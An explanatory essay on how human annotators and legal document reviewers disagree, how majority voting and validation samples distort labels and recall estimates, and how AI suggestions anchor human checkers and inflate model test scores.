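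None of these studies asked annotators whether a complaint was credible or an applicant suitable. For CVs, the best-known evidence is a 2004 hiring experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, which Mansfield and colleagues cite. Employers called back fewer applicants with names common among Black Americans than with names common among White Americans, although the CVs were otherwise identical. A company that trains a model on its past shortlists uses decisions like these as its labels.

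Hiding names removes only some of the clues to a person's race. California requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from a report without names, skin colour or explicit mentions of race. Walia and colleagues tested how well a statistical model could tell which arrestees were White, using clues that a language model had scored in 1,445 reports. Given one White and one non-White arrestee from the same county, the model correctly told them apart 82% of the time with the full reports, where chance is 50%. Redacting what the law requires lowered this to 70%, and also removing locations and further physical details lowered it to 63%. An applicant's address or school could give similar clues to someone reading a CV.

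### How poorly group membership predicts one person's label

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether annotators' backgrounds help predict their labels. They used 147,297 ratings from 2,614 Americans, including the email ratings from POPQUORN, and trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's rating of a text. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

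For annotators whose earlier ratings were in the training data, the demographic details helped a little and the number helped much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. For new annotators, the demographic details barely improved on the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues found that the improvement from demographic details came mostly from annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data. For these people, the profile worked as another identification number. Annotators with common profiles showed no consistent gain, so the model had learned the habits of particular people and very little about groups. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), an earlier study by Orlikowski and others using a different kind of model, also found no strong evidence that demographic details improve such predictions.

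This result is compatible with Pei and Jurgens, who found group differences in some of the same data. Suppose two equally large groups differ by 0.2 points on average, while individuals typically differ from their own group's average by a full point. Group membership then explains about 1% of the variation in ratings, too little to predict one person's rating. But if only one group labelled a dataset, the average rating would still differ by 0.2 points from the other group's, however many ratings were collected.

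All of the annotators in *Beyond Demographics* lived in the United States, so the study can't show how well nationality predicts a label. Nationality probably predicts labels for notation very well, because nearly everyone in a country learns the same date order. The low agreement within the regions of *D3CODE* suggests that it predicts labels for tone poorly. Hiring annotators from the right country therefore helps much more with dates than with rudeness.

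### What a majority vote does to a 70/30 split

When annotators disagree, the usual solution is to take a majority vote. Suppose ten people read each of 100 complaints, and each time seven call it rude and three do not. Majority voting discards the 300 "not rude" votes and labels all 100 complaints "rude" in the training data, as if everyone had agreed.

Smaller panels are less predictable. If each annotator independently has a probability *p* of choosing an answer, the probability that this answer wins among an odd number *n* of annotators is

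$$P(\text{win}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* of the *n* annotators choose it. With *p* at 0.7, the results are:

| Annotators per document | Share of labels that follow the 70% view |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 25 | 98% |

Under majority voting, the more annotators a team uses, the less its labels reflect the actual split among them. Voting is useful when the minority votes are slips, such as two swapped digits, but it also removes reasonable minority views about tone from the data.

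When the majority shares a wrong assumption, voting increases the number of errors. Suppose 70% of annotators in a mixed pool read the British dates month first and 30% read them correctly. Since 36% of the dates are open to misreading, a single annotator chosen at random will get about 25% of all dates wrong on average. A majority vote of five will get about 30% wrong, because the annotators who know the convention are usually outvoted.

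The formula assumes a new panel of annotators for each document. If the same three people label everything and two of them read day-first dates as month-first, majority voting will give the wrong label to every date that can be misread this way. Similarly, if the same people are always in the minority on tone, their view will never reach the training data.

A vote can also exclude a group because it is small. Pei and Jurgens compared new ratings of 1,500 Reddit comments with the comments' existing offensiveness scores. The correlation was 0.66 for White annotators' ratings but only about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators' ratings. They think this suggests that mostly White people produced the original scores. They may be right, but their sample mirrored the US population and each comment had about nine ratings, so the Black average was often one person's rating, while the White average combined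 about six. Averages over fewer people are noisier, which would lower the correlation even if the groups held identical views.

### Inviting annotators' views or prescribing one

The best alternative to majority voting depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guideline. Under a descriptive guideline, annotators give their own views, so the labels work like survey responses. A prescriptive guideline sets out one view for all annotators to apply. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets use neither approach, so their labels neither represent people's opinions nor follow a consistent rule.

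To show the difference, they divided 60 annotators into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group gave their personal opinions, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.20. The second followed detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition of hate speech, and their agreement was 0.15, no better than the first group's. The short definition apparently left people to rely on their own views. Similarly, a guideline that defines "invoice date" only as the date of the invoice would probably leave annotators to read 03/04/2026 in whichever date format they are used to.

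A date field needs a prescriptive guideline because the supplier meant one particular day. The rule could be to read numeric dates in the order customary at the supplier's address, and to flag the invoice if another date on it contradicts that order. Software needs such rules too. The language-model prompt in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) gives the order of Vietnamese names as family name, middle name, given name. Walia and colleagues found that their first instructions for bc2 missed police shorthand such as "W/F" for a white woman. After they fixed this and similar gaps, the share of reports with any missed item fell from 30.0% to 6.7%, though they measured this on the same reports in which they found the gaps.

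A rule can still be wrong, for example if its author reads dates month first. This is the main reason to recruit people who know where the documents come from, at least to write and check the rules. Seventeen annotators, proficient in Bangla and trained for two days, labelled *BaFCo*, a dataset of government forms from Bangladesh (Azad, Apan and colleagues, 2026). Their labels agreed almost perfectly with those of the experts who reviewed them, with a chance-corrected score of 0.974. However, the experts were checking existing labels, which tends to raise agreement, and no group without Bangla did the same work, so the result does not show how much local knowledge helped.

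For tone, a descriptive guideline is usually the better choice. If a company wants to know how its customers will take a letter, their disagreement is part of the answer, and the team can keep the whole distribution of labels. Suppose a share *q* of the annotators call a letter rude and the model gives "rude" a probability *p*. Training on the distribution then typically minimises

$$L(p) = -q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

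which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. With a 70/30 split, the model learns to answer 70%. A majority vote sets *q* to 1 and pushes the model towards certainty, and a letter that divides opinion may then pass the confidence threshold without anyone reading it.

An accurate distribution of labels needs many annotators. Five people can't produce a 70/30 split, and Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative distribution takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. The annotators must also come from the relevant population, which for the company's letters is its customers. An invoice date has only one correct answer, so a distribution of labels for it would be misleading.

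Another option is to model each annotator separately. Orlikowski and colleagues found that models with identification numbers came closer to the real spread of ratings on texts where people disagreed. This suits an organisation with a stable team of annotators, but each newcomer has to label some examples before the model can predict their views. Someone must also decide whose predicted view the system should act on. (Models that estimate annotators' error rates, which a later section covers, have a different aim, because they assume that each item has one right answer.)

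Labelling tone sometimes requires a prescriptive guideline. If a complaints office must pass on every letter that contains a threat, it needs one definition of a threat, whatever its annotators feel. To keep such a definition under scrutiny, annotators can record which guideline they relied on for each label, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. If they cite the same guideline for opposite labels, it probably needs rewriting, and if they can't find one to cite, the guidelines have a gap.

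Whichever kind of guideline a team chooses, it should store every annotator's individual label, from which it can calculate a majority at any time. If it stores only the majority, it can't recover the individual labels.

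## How reviewers of the same documents come to differ

A person's background is a weak predictor of how they will label a document, so most of the difference between reviewers must have other causes. Legal document review is a good setting for studying those causes, because the reviewers share a profession, a briefing and a written definition of what to look for.

In a lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over documents on particular subjects. Lawyers call a document that falls within such a request "responsive", which roughly means relevant. Junior lawyers usually decide whether each document is responsive, and a senior lawyer answers for the result in court.

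### How a reviewer's decisions steer the search

Large legal cases involve too many documents for anyone to read, so lawyers use technology-assisted review, in which a model trained on reviewers' relevance decisions selects or ranks further documents. Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, report that courts in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia have approved it. They invented a form of technology-assisted review called continuous active learning. They also wrote much of the research on how reviewers disagree, and some of that research compares their method with competing products.

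Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, describe a version that needs very little setting up:

1. Find one relevant document with an ordinary search, or write an artificial one from the text of the request.
2. Add 100 random documents from the collection and temporarily label them "not relevant".
3. Train a model on these labels, then take the random documents out again.
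4. Give the reviewer the documents that the model scores highest. The first batch contains only one.
5. Add the reviewer's decisions to the training set.
6. Increase the batch size by a tenth, rounded up, and return to step 2. Stop when the reviewer has found enough relevant documents.

The reviewer's decisions determine which documents the model selects next and when the search ends. If a reviewer starts marking routine newsletters as relevant, the model will select more newsletters, and it will take longer to run out of documents that the reviewer considers relevant.

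### Seven teams and one set of documents

*Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?* (Barnett and Godjevac, 2011) describes a company that gave five review providers the same 28,000 documents to help it choose one. The company's outside law firm also reviewed the documents, to serve as the standard. When this didn't settle the choice, the company added the decisions of a second law firm. Each team had about three hours of training on the case and received the same written protocol. The teams judged each email and its attachments as a single unit. After removing units with technical or coding errors, Barnett and Godjevac had 12,130 left to compare.

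All seven teams agreed on 43% of the units, marking 34% as not relevant and 9% as relevant. The strictest team marked 23% as relevant and the most generous marked 54%. The company never determined a winner because it didn't trust either law firm's answers enough to use them as the gold standard.

The seven teams' 43% agreement is better than it sounds, because they would have agreed on only about 3% of the units if each had accepted units at random at its own rate. Barnett and Godjevac argue that relevance is a matter of degree and that each team draws the line in a different place. As a rough test of this idea using their figures, suppose that all the teams would have ranked the units in the same order and differed only in where they drew the line. They would then all have accepted the 23% that the strictest team accepted and rejected the 46% that the most generous team rejected, so they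 would have agreed on 69%. The 26-point gap between this and the actual 43% must come from different ideas of what made a document relevant or from mistakes.

Such differences affect any model that learns from the labels. Webber and Pickens (2013), in *Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy*, trained models on labels from people other than the reviewer whose judgment of relevance was authoritative. To find as many relevant documents as with that reviewer's own labels, a user had to go 25% deeper into the ranking on average, which means reading 12,500 documents instead of 10,000. The substitute labels harmed the models' yes-or-no classifications more than their rankings. This would make sense if the substitute reviewers mostly differed in how relevant a document had to be to count, since that can leave the order of the documents almost unchanged.

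*Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence* (Roegiest and McNulty, 2019) compares how nine lawyers at Kira Systems, a maker of contract software, marked five kinds of clause in 50 contracts, as they would before a merger. Roegiest and McNulty also trained a separate model on each lawyer's markings. The lawyers mostly agreed on where the clauses were, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.74 to 0.77, but less on how much text to mark. For one kind of clause, the number of passages each lawyer marked ranged from 37 to 83. Lawyers with a lot of experience in this work did not agree with each other noticeably more than the others did.

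On 20 new contracts, the lawyers' models agreed with each other about as much as the lawyers had, at 0.70 to 0.74. Roegiest and McNulty take this as a sign that the models had learned their trainers' habits, if imperfectly. This is rather weak evidence, because the models could disagree as often as the lawyers did but for different reasons. Two of the lawyers also marked the new contracts, and their agreement with their own models was only 0.56 and 0.67. Some of the differences between the models probably came from training on just 50 contracts.

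### Mistakes or opinions

Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, argue that most disagreements between reviewers come from mistakes rather than differing opinions about relevance. If so, more careful checking could produce a single correct set of labels to train or test a model on, but no such set exists where relevance is a matter of opinion.

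Low agreement between reviewers does not prove that a question has no right answer. In one game, eleven people, most of them well-known lawyers and judges, looked at 25 drawings of the letter T and picked out those that were taller than they were wide, without using a ruler. Their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%, and many pairs of players disagreed as often as document reviewers do, although a ruler would have settled every case.

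Grossman and Cormack studied the TREC 2009 Legal Track, a research exercise in which teams searched a large collection of company emails for documents that matched seven mock legal requests. Law students and contract lawyers first judged a sample of the documents, and the research teams could appeal their decisions. For each request, a senior lawyer called the Topic Authority wrote the guidelines and ruled on the appeals.

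The Topic Authorities reversed 28.8% of the decisions marking a document relevant and 2.6% of those marking it not relevant. They removed 1,552 documents from the relevant set and added 1,100 to it, because far more documents had originally been marked not relevant. The rates also varied widely by subject. Among documents marked relevant, the reversal rate was 2.5% for a request about football betting and 60% for one about a type of commodity deal.

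For each request, Grossman and Cormack took up to 50 decisions of each kind that the Topic Authority had reversed, and one of them compared every document with the guidelines. They judged the Topic Authority clearly right in nearly 90% of the cases and clearly wrong in about 5%, although they had expected most cases to be borderline. In one clear case, the first reviewer had marked an email containing the phrase "rip it to shreds" as relevant to the destruction of documents.

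Grossman and Cormack's decisions about what was arguable are open to objection because, as they admit, they were not independent. Cormack had taken part in the exercise, and Grossman had been the Topic Authority for the request about destroying documents. They ran one blind check, in which Grossman re-reviewed, without seeing anyone's labels, the ten documents from that request on which Cormack had either contradicted her or found the answer arguable. She repeated her original decision on five, reversed it on three and called two arguable.

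Cormack had called nine of those ten documents arguable and Grossman had called two arguable, but only one document was on both lists. These were the hardest 10 of 100 documents, so the result can't give an overall error rate. It does suggest that even two close collaborators may not agree on which documents are arguable, and the figure of 90% depends on that judgement.

The appeals may also have included too many clear mistakes, because a team had little reason to appeal if it expected to lose. Grossman and Cormack think the appeals instead concentrated on controversial documents. Both could be true. The study is good evidence that plain mistakes cause many disagreements, but it doesn't establish that they cause nine in ten.

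William Webber, who also co-wrote the study on substitute reviewers, offers a more practical answer in *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?* (2012). He treats the senior lawyer who certifies the documents to the court as the authority on relevance, so any departure from that lawyer's view is an error by definition. The utility bill was similar once the organisation had decided what it needed.

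Webber's definition is only as reliable as the senior lawyer is consistent. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) treats human labels as indirect evidence of a property that is sometimes ambiguous, rather than as the truth. In its case study, a state archivist judged the same emails at two times. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports the archivist's overlap, which is the number of documents marked both times divided by the number marked at least once. It was 0.81 for emails under a legal hold and 0.60 for public records. In other studies, the overlap between different professional reviewers was 0.16 to 0.35. The collections differed, so the comparison is loose, but reviewers probably differ from each other more than their own inconsistency would explain.

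### Four barristers and one definition of relevance

Most of these studies compare finished labels, which can't show when the reviewers began to differ. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues (2024) could observe differences as they arose. The administrators of a collapsed Irish insurance company were suing its former auditors for about $1 billion and had over 300 million documents to search. The reviewers were experienced barristers, paid at commercial rates, who worked in pairs or in groups of four. They reviewed for one broad category at a time, out of ten that the project team had made by combining 70 requests.

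Each barrister also received 10% of their partner's documents, so that the team could see quickly whether the two were diverging. Agreement on these shared documents was above 80% in eight of the twelve reviews and reached 97% in one. The lowest figure, 56%, came from a pair who had attended the same briefing and discussed what should count as relevant. Another pair had agreed on 89% in an earlier review of the same category, so the category's definition alone can't explain the low figure.

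The clearest case of divergence involved four barristers, whom Harbison and colleagues call A, L, D and J. In continuous active learning, the share of relevant documents in each new batch should fall as the search runs out of them. The four barristers saw this happen at very different times:

| Batch | A | L | D | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 92% | 82% | 92% | 100% |
| 30 | 25% | 42% | 76% | 100% |
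| 35 | 3% | 25% | 59% | 100% |
| 39 | finished | 3% | 15% | 97% |
| 42 | finished | finished | 3% | 87% |
| 47 | finished | finished | finished | 86% |
| 52 | finished | finished | finished | 10% |

J continued for ten batches after the last colleague had stopped. Each batch held 200 to 500 documents, so J read another 2,000 to 5,000 and marked most of them as relevant. The other three reviewers had not settled on a shared standard either, since by batch 35 D was still accepting 59% of the documents and A only 3%.

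Harbison and colleagues saw the same thing in other reviews, with different people, software and categories. They describe two main ways it happened. Some reviewers gradually built their own definition of relevance from the documents they had already read. Others came to associate certain words or phrases with relevance, usually wrongly. The reviewers had the correct definition in their briefing notes throughout, but they had stopped applying it. This seemed to happen more often the longer a review went on. In many cases, Harbison and colleagues would say that the unusual reviewer understood the question differently, not that they were wrong.

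The software also seemed to affect the reviewers. Cormack and Grossman's tool sent batches with many relevant documents, and reviewers appeared more willing to accept doubtful ones. A competing commercial tool mixed in low-scoring documents to teach its model where the boundary lay, and this seemed to make reviewers lose track of the definition. These observations come from a project designed to test the software, and Harbison and colleagues don't report how often each cause occurred.

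They also claim that reviewers often disagree fundamentally. For three categories, they replaced the yes-or-no choice with four grades: "strongly agree", "agree", "unsure" and "not relevant". In one category, the partners' grades were at least two steps apart on 20% of the documents. But most of those cases were "agree" against "not relevant", and reviewers seldom chose "unsure", the grade between them, so two people with only slightly different views could easily end up two steps apart. Across all three categories, the partners gave opposite extremes to about 3% of the documents, or 12% of those on which they disagreed. That is still a lot for trained barristers, but most disagreements could have been about where to draw the line.

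The shared documents were useful for detecting when a pair's judgments had diverged, but they did not prevent it. Checks by another lawyer were less useful than the team had hoped. In five of the reviews, solicitors who knew the case well judged the shared documents, and they disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other. In J's category, for example, two paired barristers agreed on 74% of their shared documents, while the solicitors agreed with one on 72% and the other on 69%. Harbison and colleagues doubt that a third opinion adds much when reviewers already work in pairs. They conclude that a gold standard for relevance in legal work is unlikely to exist. This is a change for Grossman and Cormack, who argued in 2012 that a senior lawyer could supply a reasonable one.

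### Whether longer instructions help

Webber tested whether a more detailed definition would keep reviewers from drifting away from it. Two high-school students working as interns reviewed documents for the TREC request about destroying documents. They had only the request, which is one long sentence, for some documents, and also had the Topic Authority's five pages of guidelines, with examples, for others. Each condition covered about 234 documents, most of which had been the subject of appeals and were presumably difficult.

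The students' chance-corrected agreement with each other was 0.52 with the short instructions and 0.53 with the long ones. Agreement with the official answers rose from 0.45 to 0.56 for one student and fell from 0.71 to 0.64 for the other. None of these changes was statistically significant. The experiment involved only two students and one request. Webber had planned it to detect a rise of about 0.23, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

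In the earlier experiment on hateful posts, by contrast, detailed guidelines raised agreement sharply. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the starting points may explain much of the difference. The people who labelled posts without guidelines had only their own opinions to go on, while Webber's students always had a fairly specific request. The first page of instructions probably improves agreement more than the next four pages do.

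Discussion had a more visible effect. When the two students went through the documents again together, their agreement rose to at least 0.95. Only one of them moved significantly closer to the official answers, and Webber suspects that this student had simply adopted the other's view. High agreement after a discussion can therefore mean only that one reviewer persuaded the other.

Barnett and Godjevac recommend that experts give reviewers prompt and continuous feedback during the review. This seems better suited to correcting drift than longer written instructions at the start, since the Irish barristers had the right definition and had stopped using it. None of these studies tested this.

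### How validation samples overstate recall

Before lawyers hand over the documents, they usually estimate recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review has found:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant documents found}}{\text{relevant documents found} + \text{relevant documents missed}}$$

A common way to estimate how many relevant documents a review missed is an elusion test, in which a reviewer checks a random sample of the unread documents. Suppose a review has found 8,000 relevant documents and left 100,000 unread. If the reviewer marks 20 documents in a sample of 1,000 as relevant, the estimate is 2,000 missed documents and a recall of 80%. A stricter reviewer who marks only 5 of the same 1,000 would estimate 500 missed documents and a recall of 94%.

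Everyone working on the review would like recall to be higher. Harbison and colleagues argue that this makes reviewers stricter on the sample used to measure recall than they were during the review, whether or not they notice it. Someone who accepted doubtful documents for months may reject similar ones when accepting them would lower the score. A vague definition makes this easier. One of the Irish categories was so ambiguous that reviewers could justify rejecting nearly every document in the sample, and its two elusion tests gave recall of 98% and 100%.

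The rest of the Irish results are more mixed. In six categories, the team could compare the commercial tool's elusion tests with a fuller method, which also counted relevant documents that reviewers had mislabelled or that only the competing system had found. The original reviewers' elusion tests gave higher recall in five of the six. If this were mainly because they wanted a good result, a different pair of reviewers should have reported lower figures. Instead, the second pair reported higher figures in six of all ten categories, though they may have wanted the project to succeed just as much. The results show that elusion figures are unreliable, but they are weaker evidence that the reviewers' wish for a good result was the cause.

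In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) propose building blind relevance assessments into the review itself. A reviewer who doesn't know which decisions will count towards the recall figure can't be stricter with them.

Review teams can badly overstate their recall without meaning to. In 2026, the law firm Redgrave had 24 reviewers use Relativity's active-learning software to review a collection of 45,004 documents from an opioid manufacturer. The team's own check put recall at 100%, according to the legal technology analyst Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*. An expert's judgements on a random sample of the whole collection put it at 64%. The check had sampled only the documents that the process had set aside, so it missed the relevant ones that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. Cormack and Grossman later analysed the same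 data and found that the software had sent the reviewers 97% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and that the reviewers had rejected about a third of them.

### What changes when a language model does the reading

Redgrave's main purpose was to compare this process with a language model. The study's lead author, Keeling, reports in *Results Are In*, an article on Relativity's website, that the company's language-model product found 88% of the relevant documents, compared with 64% for the reviewers. It needed 18 hours of a lawyer's time instead of 1,123. Its precision, the share of selected documents that were relevant, was lower, at 29% compared with 39%.

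Cormack and Grossman object that the comparison treats the two systems differently. A document chosen by the active-learning software counted only if a reviewer accepted it, while the language model's choices counted without human review. If reviewers had checked both systems' choices, recall would have been 64% for active learning and about 60% for the language model. With no review of either, it would have been 97% and 88%.

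The second comparison makes active learning look better than it is, because its software sent reviewers 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, and the expert would have judged fewer than one in ten of those relevant. Cormack and Grossman accept that reviewing so many documents would be too expensive in practice. Their general point still holds, because much of the reported gap between 88% and 64% comes from disagreement between the reviewers and the expert.

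The reviewers marked roughly 70% more documents as relevant than the expert did, yet they missed a third of the ones the expert marked. The reviewers and the expert must have been looking for partly different things, as well as differing in how strict they were. The test was difficult because a document counted only if it showed that the company had followed, broken or recklessly disregarded federal rules, and a mention of opioid sales was not enough.

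Cormack and Grossman also trained one of their own systems on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions. Its overlap with the expert was 0.36, slightly better than the reviewers' 0.32. With only 73 relevant documents in the expert's sample, the difference could be due to chance, but a model can be more accurate than the reviewers who labelled its training data if some of their errors are random.

The same researchers had argued earlier about human checks of documents selected by software. In *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) recalculated the results of a study by Keeling and others. By their figures, the human check raised precision from 81 to 89% but lowered recall from 75 to 72%. The original study had put precision after the check at 96%. In *Humans Against the Machines*, Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2024) deny that they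 made a material error.

Language models have also done well on a task closer to ordinary business documents. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) compared them with lawyers and billing specialists who check law firms' invoices line by line. The researchers work for Onit, which sells software for legal departments. The best models had an F-score (a combination of precision and recall) of 81%, and the best group of people had 43%. An F-score measures agreement with one set of reference answers, so a low score can come from careless reading or from a different interpretation of the billing rules.

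A language model can apply the same prompt to every document, which should protect it from the gradual drift seen in J. But Cormack and Grossman point out that whoever writes the prompt has their own idea of relevance, just as the reviewers and the expert do. If 24 reviewers misread a request in different ways, their disagreements will show that something is wrong, whereas if the prompt's writer misreads it, the model can repeat the error across all 45,004 documents without producing any disagreement.

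## How a model's suggestion changes a reviewer's decision

A person checking the language model's answers might catch the prompt writer's error, but would see each answer before judging the document. This is called dependent review, and census offices found decades ago that people who check work this way miss many errors they would not have made themselves.

### What census offices learned about checkers

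Census staff used to read people's written answers about their jobs and give each one a numeric code. The work was difficult, and coders often got 10 to 20% of occupations and industries wrong. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, describes the usual safeguard: a second coder saw the first coder's number and changed it if it looked wrong. Swedish officials took this method for granted until results from the US Census Bureau prompted them to evaluate it in 1967. Lyberg reports that checkers tend to leave wrong codes unchanged, and that the Swedish agency assumed, as a rule of thumb, that they miss half of them. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, report that checkers in experiments missed at least half.

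Coders miss so many mistakes because they see the existing code, not because they lack skill. A coder who gets 10% of answers wrong when working alone would probably get most of the first coder's wrongly coded answers right if they were shown without the codes. The share would be lower than 90%, because vague answers are hard for everyone.

Lyberg concluded that better coders should do the coding and weaker coders should check it, though most managers would do the opposite. Suppose an office has two equally large groups of coders, one with a 10% error rate and the other with 20%, and checkers catch half the errors. The final error rate will be 10% if the weaker group does the coding and 5% if the better group does. This works only if weaker coders catch as large a share of errors as better ones, but Lyberg says that the share was fairly stable. Planners suggested this arrangement for both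 the 1965 and the 1970 Swedish censuses, and managers resisted it.

Checkers also overlook missing items. Lyberg and colleagues asked people to check lists of housing units, and the checkers added only 81% of the units missing from them. An invoice reviewer has a similar problem when the model skips a field, since there is no value on the screen to question.

### How 2,784 people checked emissions figures

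*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on checking a model's extractions from documents. The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the United States through a crowdworking site and showed each person ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. With each table, participants saw a value for a particular year and type of emissions, presented as an AI's suggestion, and judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, basing the errors on those that language models had made on such tables. Experts had already established the right answers.

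The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, to test whether early impressions mattered. Only the other seven counted towards people's scores. Four of these were wrong and three were right, which allowed Beck and colleagues to measure two kinds of mistake:

$$\text{undercorrection rate} = \frac{\text{wrong suggestions accepted}}{\text{wrong suggestions shown}}$$

$$\text{overcorrection rate} = \frac{\text{correct suggestions rejected}}{\text{correct suggestions shown}}$$

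How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type:

| What was wrong with the suggested value | How often people caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt, for example with two digits confused | 82% |
| Taken from the wrong cell (another year or type of emissions) | about 77% |
| Did not meet the definitions | 31% |

Every screen showed the definitions, which required, for instance, that a value cover the whole company and be an absolute amount rather than a percentage. More than two-thirds of people still accepted a value that did not meet them. Only a few tables represented each type of error, so the 31% may partly reflect one unusually hard table.

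It is also unclear how much of this was anchoring, the pull of a first suggestion on a later judgement. The suggestion for one table, from BlackBerry's report, was correct, but recognising this took specialist knowledge of how companies account for electricity. Only 21% of participants got it right, so most rejected the supposed AI suggestion, which they would have accepted if they had simply deferred to the AI. Many participants probably didn't understand the definitions well enough to judge whether a suggestion was right or wrong. Beck and colleagues had no comparison group working without suggestions, so they couldn't separate the effect of this from the influence of the suggestions.

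Reviewers are good at catching a misread digit, which is usually label noise, but much worse at catching a value with the wrong meaning, such as a parent company in the vendor field. Errors of this second type become label bias. Handling time wouldn't reveal that reviewers were missing them, because people in the experiment spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds).

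### When extra typing helps and when it hurts

Half the participants, chosen at random, had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. The others only had to mark it as incorrect. As Beck and colleagues had predicted, people who had to type rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more of the wrong ones, but they also rejected fewer of the correct ones.

The people who had to type were slightly more accurate than those who didn't, at 68% against 66%, and the difference was statistically significant. In a regression with controls for demographics, attitudes and time spent, there was no significant difference. The direct comparison is fair because Beck and colleagues assigned the groups at random. The regression may also have removed part of the effect, since having to type can itself change how long someone spends on the task. The disagreement hardly matters, because two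 percentage points over seven tables is about one extra correct decision for every seven people.

A finding that typing makes people miss more errors, without making them less accurate, is less alarming than it sounds in the paper's summary. Whether it does harm depends on how many suggestions are wrong. If a share *w* of them are wrong, reviewers accept a share *u* of the wrong ones and reject a share *o* of the correct ones, the share of wrong decisions is

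$$w\,u + (1-w)\,o$$

The detection rates in the experiment imply that reviewers accept roughly a third of the wrong suggestions. Suppose they also replace a tenth of the correct ones with a wrong value. If 100 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, the reviewers let 33 errors through and create 90 new ones, so the data has 123 errors instead of the 100 it would have had without review. At these rates, review reduces errors only when more than about 13% of the suggestions are wrong. Experienced staff who know their own invoices should replace far fewer correct values with wrong ones. But when the model is accurate, making its answers slightly harder to change could well improve the data.

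A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographics. However, more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, which favoured participants inclined to reject them. With a model that is right 95% of the time, sceptics could lose more accuracy by rejecting correct values than they gain by catching errors.

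Two other manipulations had no clear effect. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 fee, by finishing among the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the rest. Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong also made no clear difference. Beck and colleagues think people may have judged each table separately. Another possible reason is that nobody told participants the early suggestions were wrong, so those who missed the errors had no reason to become more careful.

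### How suggestions changed the labels for conversations

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied a task with more room for interpretation than an emissions figure, which has one right answer, and they did include a group that worked without suggestions. Their 410 annotators labelled excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main dataset had 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 20 possible labels, such as "Employers" or "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

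Some annotators saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as a list below the excerpt, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or already highlighted on the form. The share of GPT-4's labels that a majority of annotators chose was 40% without suggestions and 81 to 87% with them, depending on the display. The share that all five annotators chose was 8% without suggestions and reached 38% when the labels were already highlighted, the highest of the three displays.

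GPT-4's suggestions didn't save annotators any time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident in their answers but failed the simple comprehension checks about as often as those without them.

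A change this large can alter what a dataset appears to show. Annotators working alone found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccination decision on data, which made data the rarest personal motivation. Annotators with GPT-4's list found 19, which tied data for second most common.

The second set of labels was not necessarily worse. In a 1974 anchoring experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune, and the number it landed on shifted people's estimates of an unrelated quantity. Being swayed by a random number is a mistake, but moving towards a model's suggestion may be sensible, since the suggestion is based on the text and a person choosing among 20 labels can easily overlook one. Schroeder and colleagues showed that suggestions moved the labels a long way towards the model's choices. Whether that improved the labels depends on how good those choices were, and they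 had no expert labels to settle which set was better.

### Why assisted labels inflate test scores

Labels that people produced with a model's help are a poor basis for testing that model, even if the help was good. Schroeder and colleagues scored the same model answers against two gold standards, the majority labels from people working unassisted and those from people who had seen the model's suggestions. GPT-4's F-score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. For one label, about health education and support, it rose from 0.20 to 0.76. The F-score of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had seen its own suggestions.

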